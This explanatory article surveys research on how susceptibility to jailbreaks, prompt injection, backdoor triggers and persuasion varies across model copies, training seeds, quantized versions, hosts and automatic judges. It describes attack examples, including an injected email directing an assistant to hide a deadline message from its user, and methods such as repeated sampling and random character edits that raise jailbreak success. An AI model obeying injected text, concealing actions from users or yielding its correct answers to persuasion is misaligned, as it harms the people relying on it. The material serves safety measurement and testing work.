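# How much susceptibility to manipulation varies between copies, training runs and fine-tunes of a language model

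## What can differ between two copies of a model, and how is susceptibility measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment should come next. Developers train these models to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Other people look for inputs that get around this training, and a model's susceptibility to manipulation is how readily such inputs work on it. An input that succeeds on one model can fail on another made by almost the same process. Test results are hard to interpret because a tester usually attacks a single model, while the public uses many running copies, updates and offshoots of it. How far a result carries over from one to another depends on what they have in common, which depends on how they were made.

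### From raw text to a running assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and filter a very large body of text. In pretraining, a network starts with random weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, and a training program adjusts them over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Each pretraining run produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. Much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this stage.

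Developers combine a post-trained model with a chat interface, content filters, web access and other tools to make a system. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes, so two people using the same product may not be talking to the same weights. Developers keep adjusting the system after release, often by fine-tuning, which means training the existing model a little further on new data. Outsiders can also fine-tune any model whose weights are public.

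Most of these stages involve randomness, and all of them involve deliberate choices, such as which text to keep, which refusals to teach and what standing instructions to give. A seed is a number that determines the random parts of a run. In pretraining it typically sets the starting weights and the order of the data, and in post-training the order of the examples. When the finished model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely fragments are picked.

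Training a model again with the same seed does not, under ordinary settings, reproduce it, because graphics chips do not always add numbers in the same order and rounding then gives slightly different sums. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started three training runs of a one-billion-parameter model from the same weights, with the same seed and code. After a single step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed, though only by a few parts in a million. The differences grow as training continues. When they repeated a whole pretraining run with its original seed, the final weights were about 94% as far from the original weights as those of a run with a different seed.

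### Degrees of separation

Two models, or two uses of one model, can therefore stand at several removes from each other. From closest to most distant:

| What is new | What the two still share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Another sampled answer | Weights, settings and prompt | The random draws that produce the answer |
| Another configuration | Weights | System prompt, temperature, tools or filters |
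| Another post-training seed | Pretraining run and post-training data | The order of the post-training examples |
| Another fine-tune | The released model that both start from | The data of the further training |
| Another pretraining run on the same data | Text corpus and training method | Starting weights, data order, hardware noise |
| Another data recipe | Architecture and training method | The corpus, its filtering and its mix |
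| Another developer's model | Perhaps some public text and techniques | Nearly everything else |

Models that differ only in their post-training seed are called twins, a term Chang and colleagues took from identical twins. An instance is a running model with its particular weights, settings, system prompt and tools. A fleet is all the deployed instances that a safety claim has to cover.

The ordering follows shared history, but differences in susceptibility need not follow the same order. A new system prompt changes no weights, yet it may change an answer more than a new post-training seed would. A developer releasing a new version may also change the fine-tuning data, the system prompt and the filters at the same time, so an outsider who sees an attack stop working cannot tell which change was responsible.

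### Four kinds of manipulative input

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) keeps a glossary of attacks on AI systems that covers three of the four kinds.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get round the restrictions on what a model may output. Suppose a school sets up a homework helper that must never give finished answers. A pupil asks it to write a scene in which a teacher reads the answer sheet aloud, and the helper writes the scene with the answers in it.

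A prompt injection works because software combines untrusted text with instructions from someone with more authority. In the indirect form, the attacker plants text where the model will read it, such as in a web page or document, and never talks to the model directly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario with an email assistant. The user asks for a summary of urgent messages, but a marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

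A trigger works only because someone tampered with the model at a specific earlier time, whereas other kinds of input exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training. For example, someone could slip doctored examples into the training data so that the model behaves normally until a message contains a certain rare word, and then answers in rhyme. NIST calls the pattern that sets off such behaviour a backdoor pattern. A copy of the model has the weakness if it inherited the tampering.

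Persuasion here means an argument or appeal that moves a model away from the answer it would otherwise give. For example, a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia, then switches to Sydney after a user who claims to teach geography argues for it at length. Persuasion overlaps with jailbreaking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) includes among its jailbreaks a method that rephrases harmful requests using persuasion techniques. The two are best told apart by their aim, which is a forbidden output for a jailbreak and a changed answer or decision for persuasion.

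### What counts as the same input

To compare two models, a tester has to give both the same input, which includes more than the message a person types. Software wraps the message in a chat template, a format with special markers for where each speaker's turn starts and stops. It usually also puts a system prompt in front, which holds standing instructions from the developer or the business that runs the service. Models receive instructions and data through one channel, as NIST points out, so all of this reaches the model as a single stretch of text.

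Two copies of a model normally share a chat template, so a tester can give them exactly the same text. Models from different developers have their own templates and split words into different tokens, so a tester can only give them the same message inside each model's own template. When an attack fails on the second model, the different template may be the reason.

With agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, the preceding conversation also matters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore wrote a fixed conversation for each of their 41 scenarios and left the attacker one slot to fill. The configurations still differed somewhat, because they switched off step-by-step reasoning for most of the 13 models but left it on for three, including the one with the worst result.

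### How often, and on what

The usual measure of susceptibility is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models from 2025, made by nine developers. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates depend on which attempts are counted. Across all models, participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%. If only the 67,634 attempts on which they asked for a verdict were counted, the rate would have been 12.8%.

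Many papers count requests, whereas the competition counted attempts. These papers count a request as broken if any allowed attempt succeeds. Because answers vary between attempts, allowing more of them raises the figure. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, even though the model has become no weaker.

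The effect has made published comparisons misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a comparison in which a new attack had a success rate of 0.89 on a Llama 2 model and an established attack had 0.31. The new attack had sampled 392 answers per request, while the established attack had sampled a single answer. Success rates are comparable only if the number of tries is the same, and papers often don't make that number clear.

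Even a well-defined rate is an average over prompts, so it doesn't show which prompts succeeded. A vulnerability profile does, by listing how often the model gives in to each prompt in a fixed set. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded the share of non-refusals for each prompt. Two models' profiles can be compared by their correlation, which is 1 when the models are weak and strong on the same prompts and near 0 when their weaknesses are unrelated.

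A small example shows why both measurements are necessary. Suppose models A and B are tested on the same ten manipulation prompts. A gives in on prompts 1, 2 and 3, and B on prompts 3, 4 and 5. The success rate is 30% on each model, so they would tie if ranked by success rate, but prompt 3 is the only weakness they share. An attacker who tried A's three weak prompts on B would succeed with one in three, barely better than the 30% expected from picking prompts at random. The correlation between the two profiles is only 0.05. Five of the ten prompts work on at least one of the two models, compared with three if B were an exact copy of A.

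Two models can also differ in average rate even when their profiles correlate perfectly. Suppose model C is weak on prompts 1 to 3, as A is, but gives in there on only one try in five. Its average rate is 6% against A's 30%, yet the correlation between their profiles is exactly 1, because correlation depends on the pattern across prompts and not on the level. In the 150 real models that Chang and colleagues trained, the choice of pretraining data likewise accounted for about half the variance in how often a model broke but had little effect on which prompts broke it.

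### Who decides that an attack worked

Some manipulations are easy to score. If a user talks a model out of a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, a script can detect that the letter has changed. For agents, a script can check the log for the forbidden action. Dziemian and colleagues did this in 39 of their 41 scenarios, usually with a language model also scoring whether the final reply left the user unaware of that action. Jailbreaks are harder to score because a judge, which can be a person or a program, has to read free text and decide whether it amounts to compliance. The crudest judge searches for stock phrases of refusal and records a success when it finds none. Other judges are classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to output a score, or large language models given written criteria to apply. Human readers are the reference for all of these, but they are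 too expensive for most studies.

The choice of judge can decide whether an attack appears to work. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score eight attacks on three open models. One attack translates the request into a language with little presence in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% by the refusal-phrase test, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model with written criteria. Much of the gap comes from answers that neither refuse nor help. Of 50 answers that the researchers read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Which judge is stricter also depends on the attack. For an attack that hides the request in nested fiction, the success rate was zero by the classifier and 37.3% by the language model.

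In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers and found that four widely used automatic judges performed close to chance. One judge was right on 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests and on 58% of another's. The title slightly overstates the result, because people labeled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out the easy refusals that make up most of any test.

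Chang and colleagues audited their own judge on a broader sample and estimated its accuracy at 88%. On the jailbreak prompts, however, human readers confirmed only about six in ten of the answers the judge had counted as compliant, and correcting for this cut the average compliance rate from 0.528 to 0.278. The two results are consistent because judges do well on plain refusals and badly on the odd, half-compliant text that jailbreaks tend to produce. Human readers also disagree about such text. When two of the researchers independently labelled 1,200 of these answers, their agreement score was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

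Adding more judges helps only to a limited extent, because judges can make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found kinds of request on which the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

A judge that erred equally on every model would distort the level of susceptibility and leave the ranking alone. The trouble is that errors differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

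TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates come out at 0.46 and 0.60. For that to happen the judge must recognise 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly flag 16% of failures, against 90% and 30% on the second. The systems are equally safe and one looks markedly worse, and reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not have given the problem away.

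If the two error rates were the same on every prompt, the formula would stretch and shift a model's whole profile evenly, and its correlation with another profile would not change. Errors that cluster on particular prompts can distort the correlation. Closely related models tend to word their answers alike, so the judge makes similar errors on them, and their profiles then agree more than their behaviour does. Chang and colleagues tested for this with the 1,200 hand-labelled answers, which came from four models. The correlation between twins exceeded that between models from separate pretraining runs by 0.203 with the judge's labels and by 0.156 with the human labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

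## How much does a single model vary from one attempt to the next?

Before comparing two models, a tester needs to know how much the same model's results vary between attempts. A prompt that works on model A and fails on model B may also fail on A on the next try.

### Why the same weights can refuse and then comply

The probabilities from which the software picks each fragment come from scores that the model computes. With scores *z* and temperature *T*, fragment *i* gets the probability

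exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*).

Suppose a model can open its answer to a borderline request with either a refusing word or an agreeing one, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1. The agreeing word's probability drops to about 1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 25% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the fragment with the highest score (greedy decoding), so the model should refuse every time. The opening matters because the model chooses each fragment based on the ones before it, so an answer that starts by agreeing tends to go on to comply.

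### How often decisions flip

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He gave each model 876 plainly worded harmful requests, without jailbreaks, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request counts as flipping if its answers did not all get the same label.

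| Model | Flips at temperature 0 | at 0.3 | at 0.7 | at 1.0 | Across all 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Many of these flips are only between a refusal and a partial answer. If partial answers count as refusals, the average flip rate over all 20 settings falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Flips are also more common on some subjects. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label), while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

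Larsen measured how often a small sample of answers reproduces the majority label over all of a prompt's answers, which he treated as the truth. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. To get above 97%, he recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, five at 0.7 or 1.0, and ten when a test mixes temperatures. Five is probably too few for the high temperatures, because he had only five answers per prompt at each temperature, so a sample of five necessarily matches the majority.

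A majority label also hides the cases an attacker cares about, since a prompt that gets compliance on three of 20 tries still counts as refused. In 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. Larsen estimates that an attacker would need a median of two tries for those pairs.

### Variation at temperature zero

Larsen found flips even under greedy decoding, which should remove the variation altogether. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text all five times for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) also found variation in commercial models when they sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. Haiku 4.5's responses matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons, and Sonnet 4.6's in 58.5%.

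One cause is that servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and so the rounding, which means other people's traffic can alter an answer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether this changes refusals. On three small models, automatic scoring found that 0.51% of safety labels changed with the batch. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases and found that only 17 were real changes of behaviour. Most of the others were refusals worded differently. That puts the true rate at about 0.16%. He then reran 55 suspect cases on software that does its arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size. The standard software had produced 22 changed labels, and the modified software produced none.

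Larsen's range of 5% to 12% looks far larger, but he counted a prompt if its five answers were not all given the same label, out of three possible, and an automatic judge assigned every label. The judge was inconsistent, giving mixed labels on nine of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 had given five identical answers. Batching therefore seems to add little noise to refusals, at least in small models, and sampling above temperature 0 seems to add much more.

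### What repeated tries add up to

By the formula for repeated tries, an attack that succeeds 10% of the time per try will succeed at least once in 20 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The formula holds for one prompt with a fixed chance of success. A set of prompts with an average rate of 10% can behave quite differently:

| Chance of success per try | Average over prompts | Share broken within 20 tries |
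|---|---|---|
| 10% on every prompt | 10% | 88% |
| 20% on half the prompts, 0% on the rest | 10% | 49% |
| 100% on a tenth of the prompts, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% |

Putting an average rate into the formula therefore overstates the risk whenever prompts differ, and they always do.

Temperature matters largely because it changes how success rates vary between prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 models, under each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A prompt that goes from 0% to 2% has a 63% chance of at least one success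 in 49 tries, while a prompt that falls from 60% to 40% is still almost certain to succeed at least once.

Repeating a request can work about as well as a purpose-built jailbreak. On a different set of 160 prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues took 50 answers per prompt from the smaller Llama 2 model at temperature 2 and got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which used a different judge, reported 88% for the best one on that model. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests 100 times each to a Llama 2 model at temperature 0.8. Judged by written criteria, none succeeded on a single try, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries. One of the researchers read the answers and put the share that succeeded at least once at roughly 42%.

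Testers can rarely run a thousand tries per prompt, so they extrapolate from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that applying the formula separately to each prompt's success rate over 100 tries underestimates the risk, because this method treats any prompt without a success in those tries as unbreakable. Its predictions for 1,000 tries were off by an average of 12 percentage points across combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges.

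Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success chances of different prompts follow a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. When the number of tries *N* is large, the share of prompts still unbroken then shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α). With an α of 0.4, for example, multiplying the number of tries by ten leaves about 40% as many prompts unbroken. They fitted α using 100 tries per prompt and predicted the result of 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 points.

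Which of two attacks works better can also depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters did worse on a single try than one that adds text written by a specially trained model. By 15 tries the random alterations had moved ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the added text.

The judge's mistakes affect all these estimates, and they accumulate over repeated tries as successes do. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, independently each time, it will record at least one success in 100 tries on 63% of requests, even for a model that never complies.

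### Small edits to the prompt

Random typos in a prompt have much the same effect as resampling. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 random variants of each of 450 harmful prompts, made, for example, by changing, inserting or deleting 5% of the characters. The models used greedy decoding, so nearly all the variation came from the edits. Across the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models, the largest increases in success rate over the unedited prompts were 11 to 21 percentage points. Edits scattered through the prompt usually worked better than a single block of random characters.

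The comparison is uneven because each unedited prompt had one attempt and each edited prompt had 25. Vega and colleagues also ran a fairer version, in which they sampled 25 answers to the unedited prompt at an ordinary temperature. Adding random edits to this sampling tended to lower the success rate, although deleting characters still helped on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. Most of the benefit of random edits thus seems to come from the extra attempts. Any prompt used to compare models is also only one of many near-identical wordings, and a model may refuse one and answer another.

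### Lower-precision copies and different hosts

A model's weights usually take up 16 bits each, but many hosts save memory and money by running quantized copies, which round the weights to 8 or 4 bits. Vega and colleagues compared originals with quantized copies under the same random edits. In the 8-bit copies, the edits' success rate never changed by more than 5 points. In the 4-bit copies, Llama 3 became 10.5 points easier to break on average, and Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi 3 and Vicuna became noticeably less safe, while Llama 2 and Zephyr hardly changed. Qwen 2 7B seemed to become safer, probably because its answers got worse in general. Those models are now old, but quantization didn't affect them all in the same direction, which is a reason to test the copy that users will get. Kadadekar reports that quantization had much larger effects than batching in related tests on the same equipment.

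Users of an open model often cannot tell which copy they are getting. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about a French government site where people compare models, warns that some hosts may serve lower-precision versions without saying so. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering the same open model, gpt-oss-120B, and found that their scores on a mathematics contest differed by up to 9.5 points. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, acknowledged in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that the model performs inconsistently across vendors, and released a test for checking them. A later version, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, added long mathematics problems because short tests miss some of the damage from quantization and faulty memory handling.

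The serving software can change a model's answers even when the weights are the same. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that accuracy often differs by more than several percentage points between programs running the same model. The share of answers that changed was often larger than the change in the average score, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. These studies measured accuracy and tool use, so they are only indirect evidence about manipulation.

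Some differences between services are systematic rather than random. Resellers can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper model, as *KBF* (2026) points out. Auditors can often detect this. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) detected a 10% substitution rate with a few hundred requests, and its false alarms on 26 honest services stayed within the limit its designers had set. Developers also add filters to their own models. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Anthropic's models refused biology requests far more often than other models when reached through the company's interface, and attributes this more to the access path than to the weights. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), letting a model reason longer before answering generally makes it harder to jailbreak. A tester who wants to compare weights therefore has to keep the service, filters and reasoning allowance the same.

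### Why published success rates move

Monteuuis and colleagues asked why jailbreaks with high published success rates often fail when someone else tries them. They ran four attacks on five open models and had a judge model assess each result up to ten times. When they required the judge to call a result harmful ten times in a row instead of once, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from the judge, not the attacked models. With the judge at temperature 1, requiring ten verdicts cut one attack's success rate to 32%, compared with 86% at temperature 0.

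Changing the attack's random seed also changed the success rate, usually by no more than 20 percentage points but by 50 in one set-up. That test had only ten prompts, so a single prompt could change the rate by 10 points. Even with 50 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, not counting any disagreement about which attacks succeeded.

Other choices change what the rate measures. Nguyen and colleagues first found that, on the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for one that uses nested fiction. When they gave the fiction attack five answers instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the fiction attack's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*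 that the best single version of an attack fails on some prompts where other versions of the same attack succeed.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 for text models in the previous edition. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, warns in its documentation against reading this as progress in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed.

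### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise also makes two models look less alike than they are. Suppose a model gives in half the time on average, and its true chance of giving in varies between prompts with a variance of 0.05. A single yes-or-no result per prompt adds noise with an average variance of 0.20, so only a fifth of the variation in the results reflects real differences between prompts. If an exact copy of the model were tested the same way, its results would have an expected correlation of only about 0.2 with the original's. With 20 answers per prompt, the noise variance of the average falls to 0.01 and the expected correlation rises to 0.83.

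The real share of the variation is the profile's reliability. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to use it to estimate what a correlation would be without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If two models' profiles have an observed correlation of 0.72 and both have a reliability of 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. For the exact copies in the example, the correction raises the correlation from 0.2 to 1. The correction works because independent noise widens the spread of each profile without making the two profiles move together.

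To estimate reliability, a tester can randomly split each prompt's 20 answers into two sets of ten, compute a profile from each set, and correlate the two. This correlation estimates the reliability of a profile based on ten answers per prompt, which is lower than that of the full 20. If the halves correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the full profile a reliability of 2*r* / (1 + *r*), so a correlation of 0.82 gives 0.90. Averaging over many random splits makes the result depend less on any one split.

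The correction misleads when errors are not independent. If a judge makes mistakes on the same prompts for both models, those mistakes also appear in both halves of each model's answers. They are then counted as reliable signal, and the correction enlarges them. Splitting the answers can also miss variation between hosts. If all 20 answers came from one host in one session, the halves differ only by sampling noise. If the two models ran on different hosts, the estimated reliability will then be too high and the correction too small.

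The correction also works poorly for models that rarely give in. Their prompts barely differ in true success rate, so most of the measured variation is noise and the reliability is low. The correction then divides by a small, uncertain number, and the result can be far off. For example, an observed correlation of 0.25 with both reliabilities at 0.20 gives a corrected value of 1.25, although no correlation can exceed 1. The remedy is to collect more answers per prompt or to use prompts on which the model's behaviour varies more.

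## Do models trained on the same data break on the same jailbreaks?

Once sampling noise is removed, the correlation between two models' vulnerability profiles shows how much the models themselves differ. If a developer pretrains a model again on the same text and repeats the same safety training, the second model will probably break about as often as the first, to within a few percentage points, but partly on different prompts. The main evidence is the twin study of 150 small models, in which Chang and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that work on a model depend more on its particular pretraining run than on the text used in that run.

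### Earlier work on training seeds

Models that differ only in their random seed can score alike and still behave differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added output layer differed between copies. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average.

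McCoy and colleagues then tried sentences designed to catch a model that only compares words. For instance, "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply that the pilot thanked the nurse. When subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the models that handled such sentences and the models that failed in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of possible weights where the training error is low, so runs with different seeds had reached different solutions to the same task.

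Some apparent variation between seeds is only noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Removing the part due to the choice of test examples left 0.21 and 2.08 points, so that choice explained most of the smaller model's variation but little of the larger model's.

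In each of these experiments, all the fine-tunes of a given model started from the same pretrained weights. Other groups also varied the pretraining seed, including in MultiBERTs, a set of 25 separately pretrained BERT models. According to a review by Chang and colleagues, D'Amour and colleagues showed that models of nearly equal accuracy can disagree on individual predictions, and that measures of social bias shift with the pretraining seed. But changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement on task predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed.

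Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied this question in models that write text from left to right, as chatbots do. They assembled 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy hardly differed between seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model whose training error spiked. Seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

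None of these models had learned to refuse requests. The results gave good reason to suspect that jailbreaks would also work better on some seeds than others, because jailbreaks, like McCoy's trick sentences, differ from most of the training data. But the results did not show whether identical safety training would even out this variation.

### How the twin study worked

The base models came from DataDecide, for which the Allen Institute for AI pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a text corpus plus the choices about how to filter it, remove duplicates and mix its sources. The institute trained three models per recipe, each with a different seed and on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), for a total of 75 base models.

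Chang and colleagues post-trained every base model twice with Tülu 3, an openly published procedure. The first stage trains the model on about 866,000 example conversations, of which 110,800 concern safety. The second uses about 378,000 pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

The 150 models form 75 pairs of twins (two models from the same pretraining run), 300 pairs from separate runs on the same data, and 10,800 pairs from runs on different data. The shared run is the only difference between twins and same-data pairs, so it must be the reason if twins agree more.

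Of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 2,000 came from the WildJailbreak collection. The other 1,212 came from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and combined 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates, which are reusable texts that an attacker can put any request into. The researchers removed prompts that overlapped heavily with the post-training data, since a model might refuse those only because it had trained on them. They sampled 20 answers per prompt at temperature 1, and an automatic judge, WildGuard, labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

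They also recorded their predictions before running the experiments, including that changing the data recipe would alter the profiles at least as much as changing the pretraining seed.

### Which prompts work, and how often

That prediction was wrong by a wide margin:

| Pair | Mean corrected correlation | 95% interval | Range over single pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 | 0.966 to 0.994 |
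| Two runs on the same data | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 | 0.716 to 0.857 |
| Runs on different data | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 | 0.456 to 0.863 |

The least similar twins agreed more closely than the most similar pair from separate runs. A new run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three averages was the same for all 25 recipes.

In the BERT models, by contrast, the fine-tuning seed mattered more than the pretraining seed, probably because fine-tuning BERT for a task adds an output layer with random starting weights. Post-training in the twin study added no new weights, so much less depended on its seed.

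The data had a small effect partly because the recipes were similar. All 25 draw on five source datasets, and many are differently filtered versions of the same dataset. The most unusual recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier for educational text had scored highest, and its models had an average correlation of just 0.647 with models trained on other recipes. OLMo 2 1B, a reference model from outside the collection, had different pretraining but nearly the same post-training. Its correlation with the 150 models averaged 0.636. A greater change of data or pretraining method may therefore have an effect much larger than 0.032.

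How often a model breaks follows another pattern. Chang and colleagues split the variance in the models' average rates into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

A correlation ignores the overall level, so the data can affect that level and hardly show in the profiles. But the intervals are too wide to establish that the data matters most. With a second automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, the shares were 23%, 49% and 28%, with the base model's the largest. The differences between recipes are also modest. After correction for the judge's errors, the average rate ranged from 24.6% for the most resistant recipe to 34.7% for the least resistant, and testing one model from each of two recipes ranked the recipes in the wrong order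 in 23.4% of comparisons.

### The same seed does not give the same weaknesses

If the seed determined a model's weaknesses, a developer could reproduce them by reusing the seed. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, code and data. They then post-trained each new base model with four seeds.

Models from different runs that shared this seed had a mean correlation of 0.844 (95% interval 0.835 to 0.853). With the same data recipe, the mean was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for twins, so reusing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between them. A change of equipment cannot explain the rest, because the two reruns used the same kind of machine and the same software, yet their correlation with each other was only 0.851.

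Even the small advantage of a shared seed may not be general. In the same study's tests on harmless prompts, which a model can wrongly refuse, runs with the same seed agreed slightly less (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851).

A pretraining seed sets both a model's starting weights and its data order. To separate their effects, the researchers pretrained two more models, each with the starting weights of one original run and the data order of another. The correlation averaged 0.822 when models shared only their starting weights or only their data order, and 0.823 when they shared neither. The averages are based on four base models, and leaving out one model at a time gives standard errors of about 0.04 to 0.06 for the differences between the averages. The comparison could miss a small effect, but probably not one close to the size of the twins' advantage.

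Two runs with the same seed end up with different weights because the chips add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Each update depends on the current weights, so the tiny first difference carries forward and usually grows. After 100 steps of the test runs, it had reached about 2% of the size of the weights. By step 2,500 of 69,369, the first rerun was 86% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be. The researchers suspect the backward pass of the attention layers is the source, but they did not isolate it.

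The training runs did not use the settings that force a chip to add numbers in a fixed order. With those settings and identical hardware, reusing a seed should in principle reproduce a run exactly. Under ordinary conditions it does not, and twin models share the same pretrained weights.

Rounding noise in post-training had a much smaller effect. The researchers post-trained twelve models a second time from the same base models with the same seeds, changing only how the work was split across chips. The two versions had a corrected correlation of 0.9999. Post-training starts from trained weights and changes them only a little, so small differences grow less.

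### What carries over to another run

Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliable for a model if the model failed to refuse it at least nine times in ten. A prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on its twin 75.0% of the time, on another run with the same data 60.9% of the time, and on a run with different data 58.7% of the time.

About 22% of prompts were reliable on any given model, so 60.9% is nearly three times what choosing prompts at random would achieve. Twins fall short of 100% partly because a prompt with a true success rate near 90% can score above or below that threshold in a sample of 20. Complete reversals, where a prompt worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other, were rare. They occurred for about two prompts in a thousand between two runs on the same data, and only once in 240,825 comparisons between twins.

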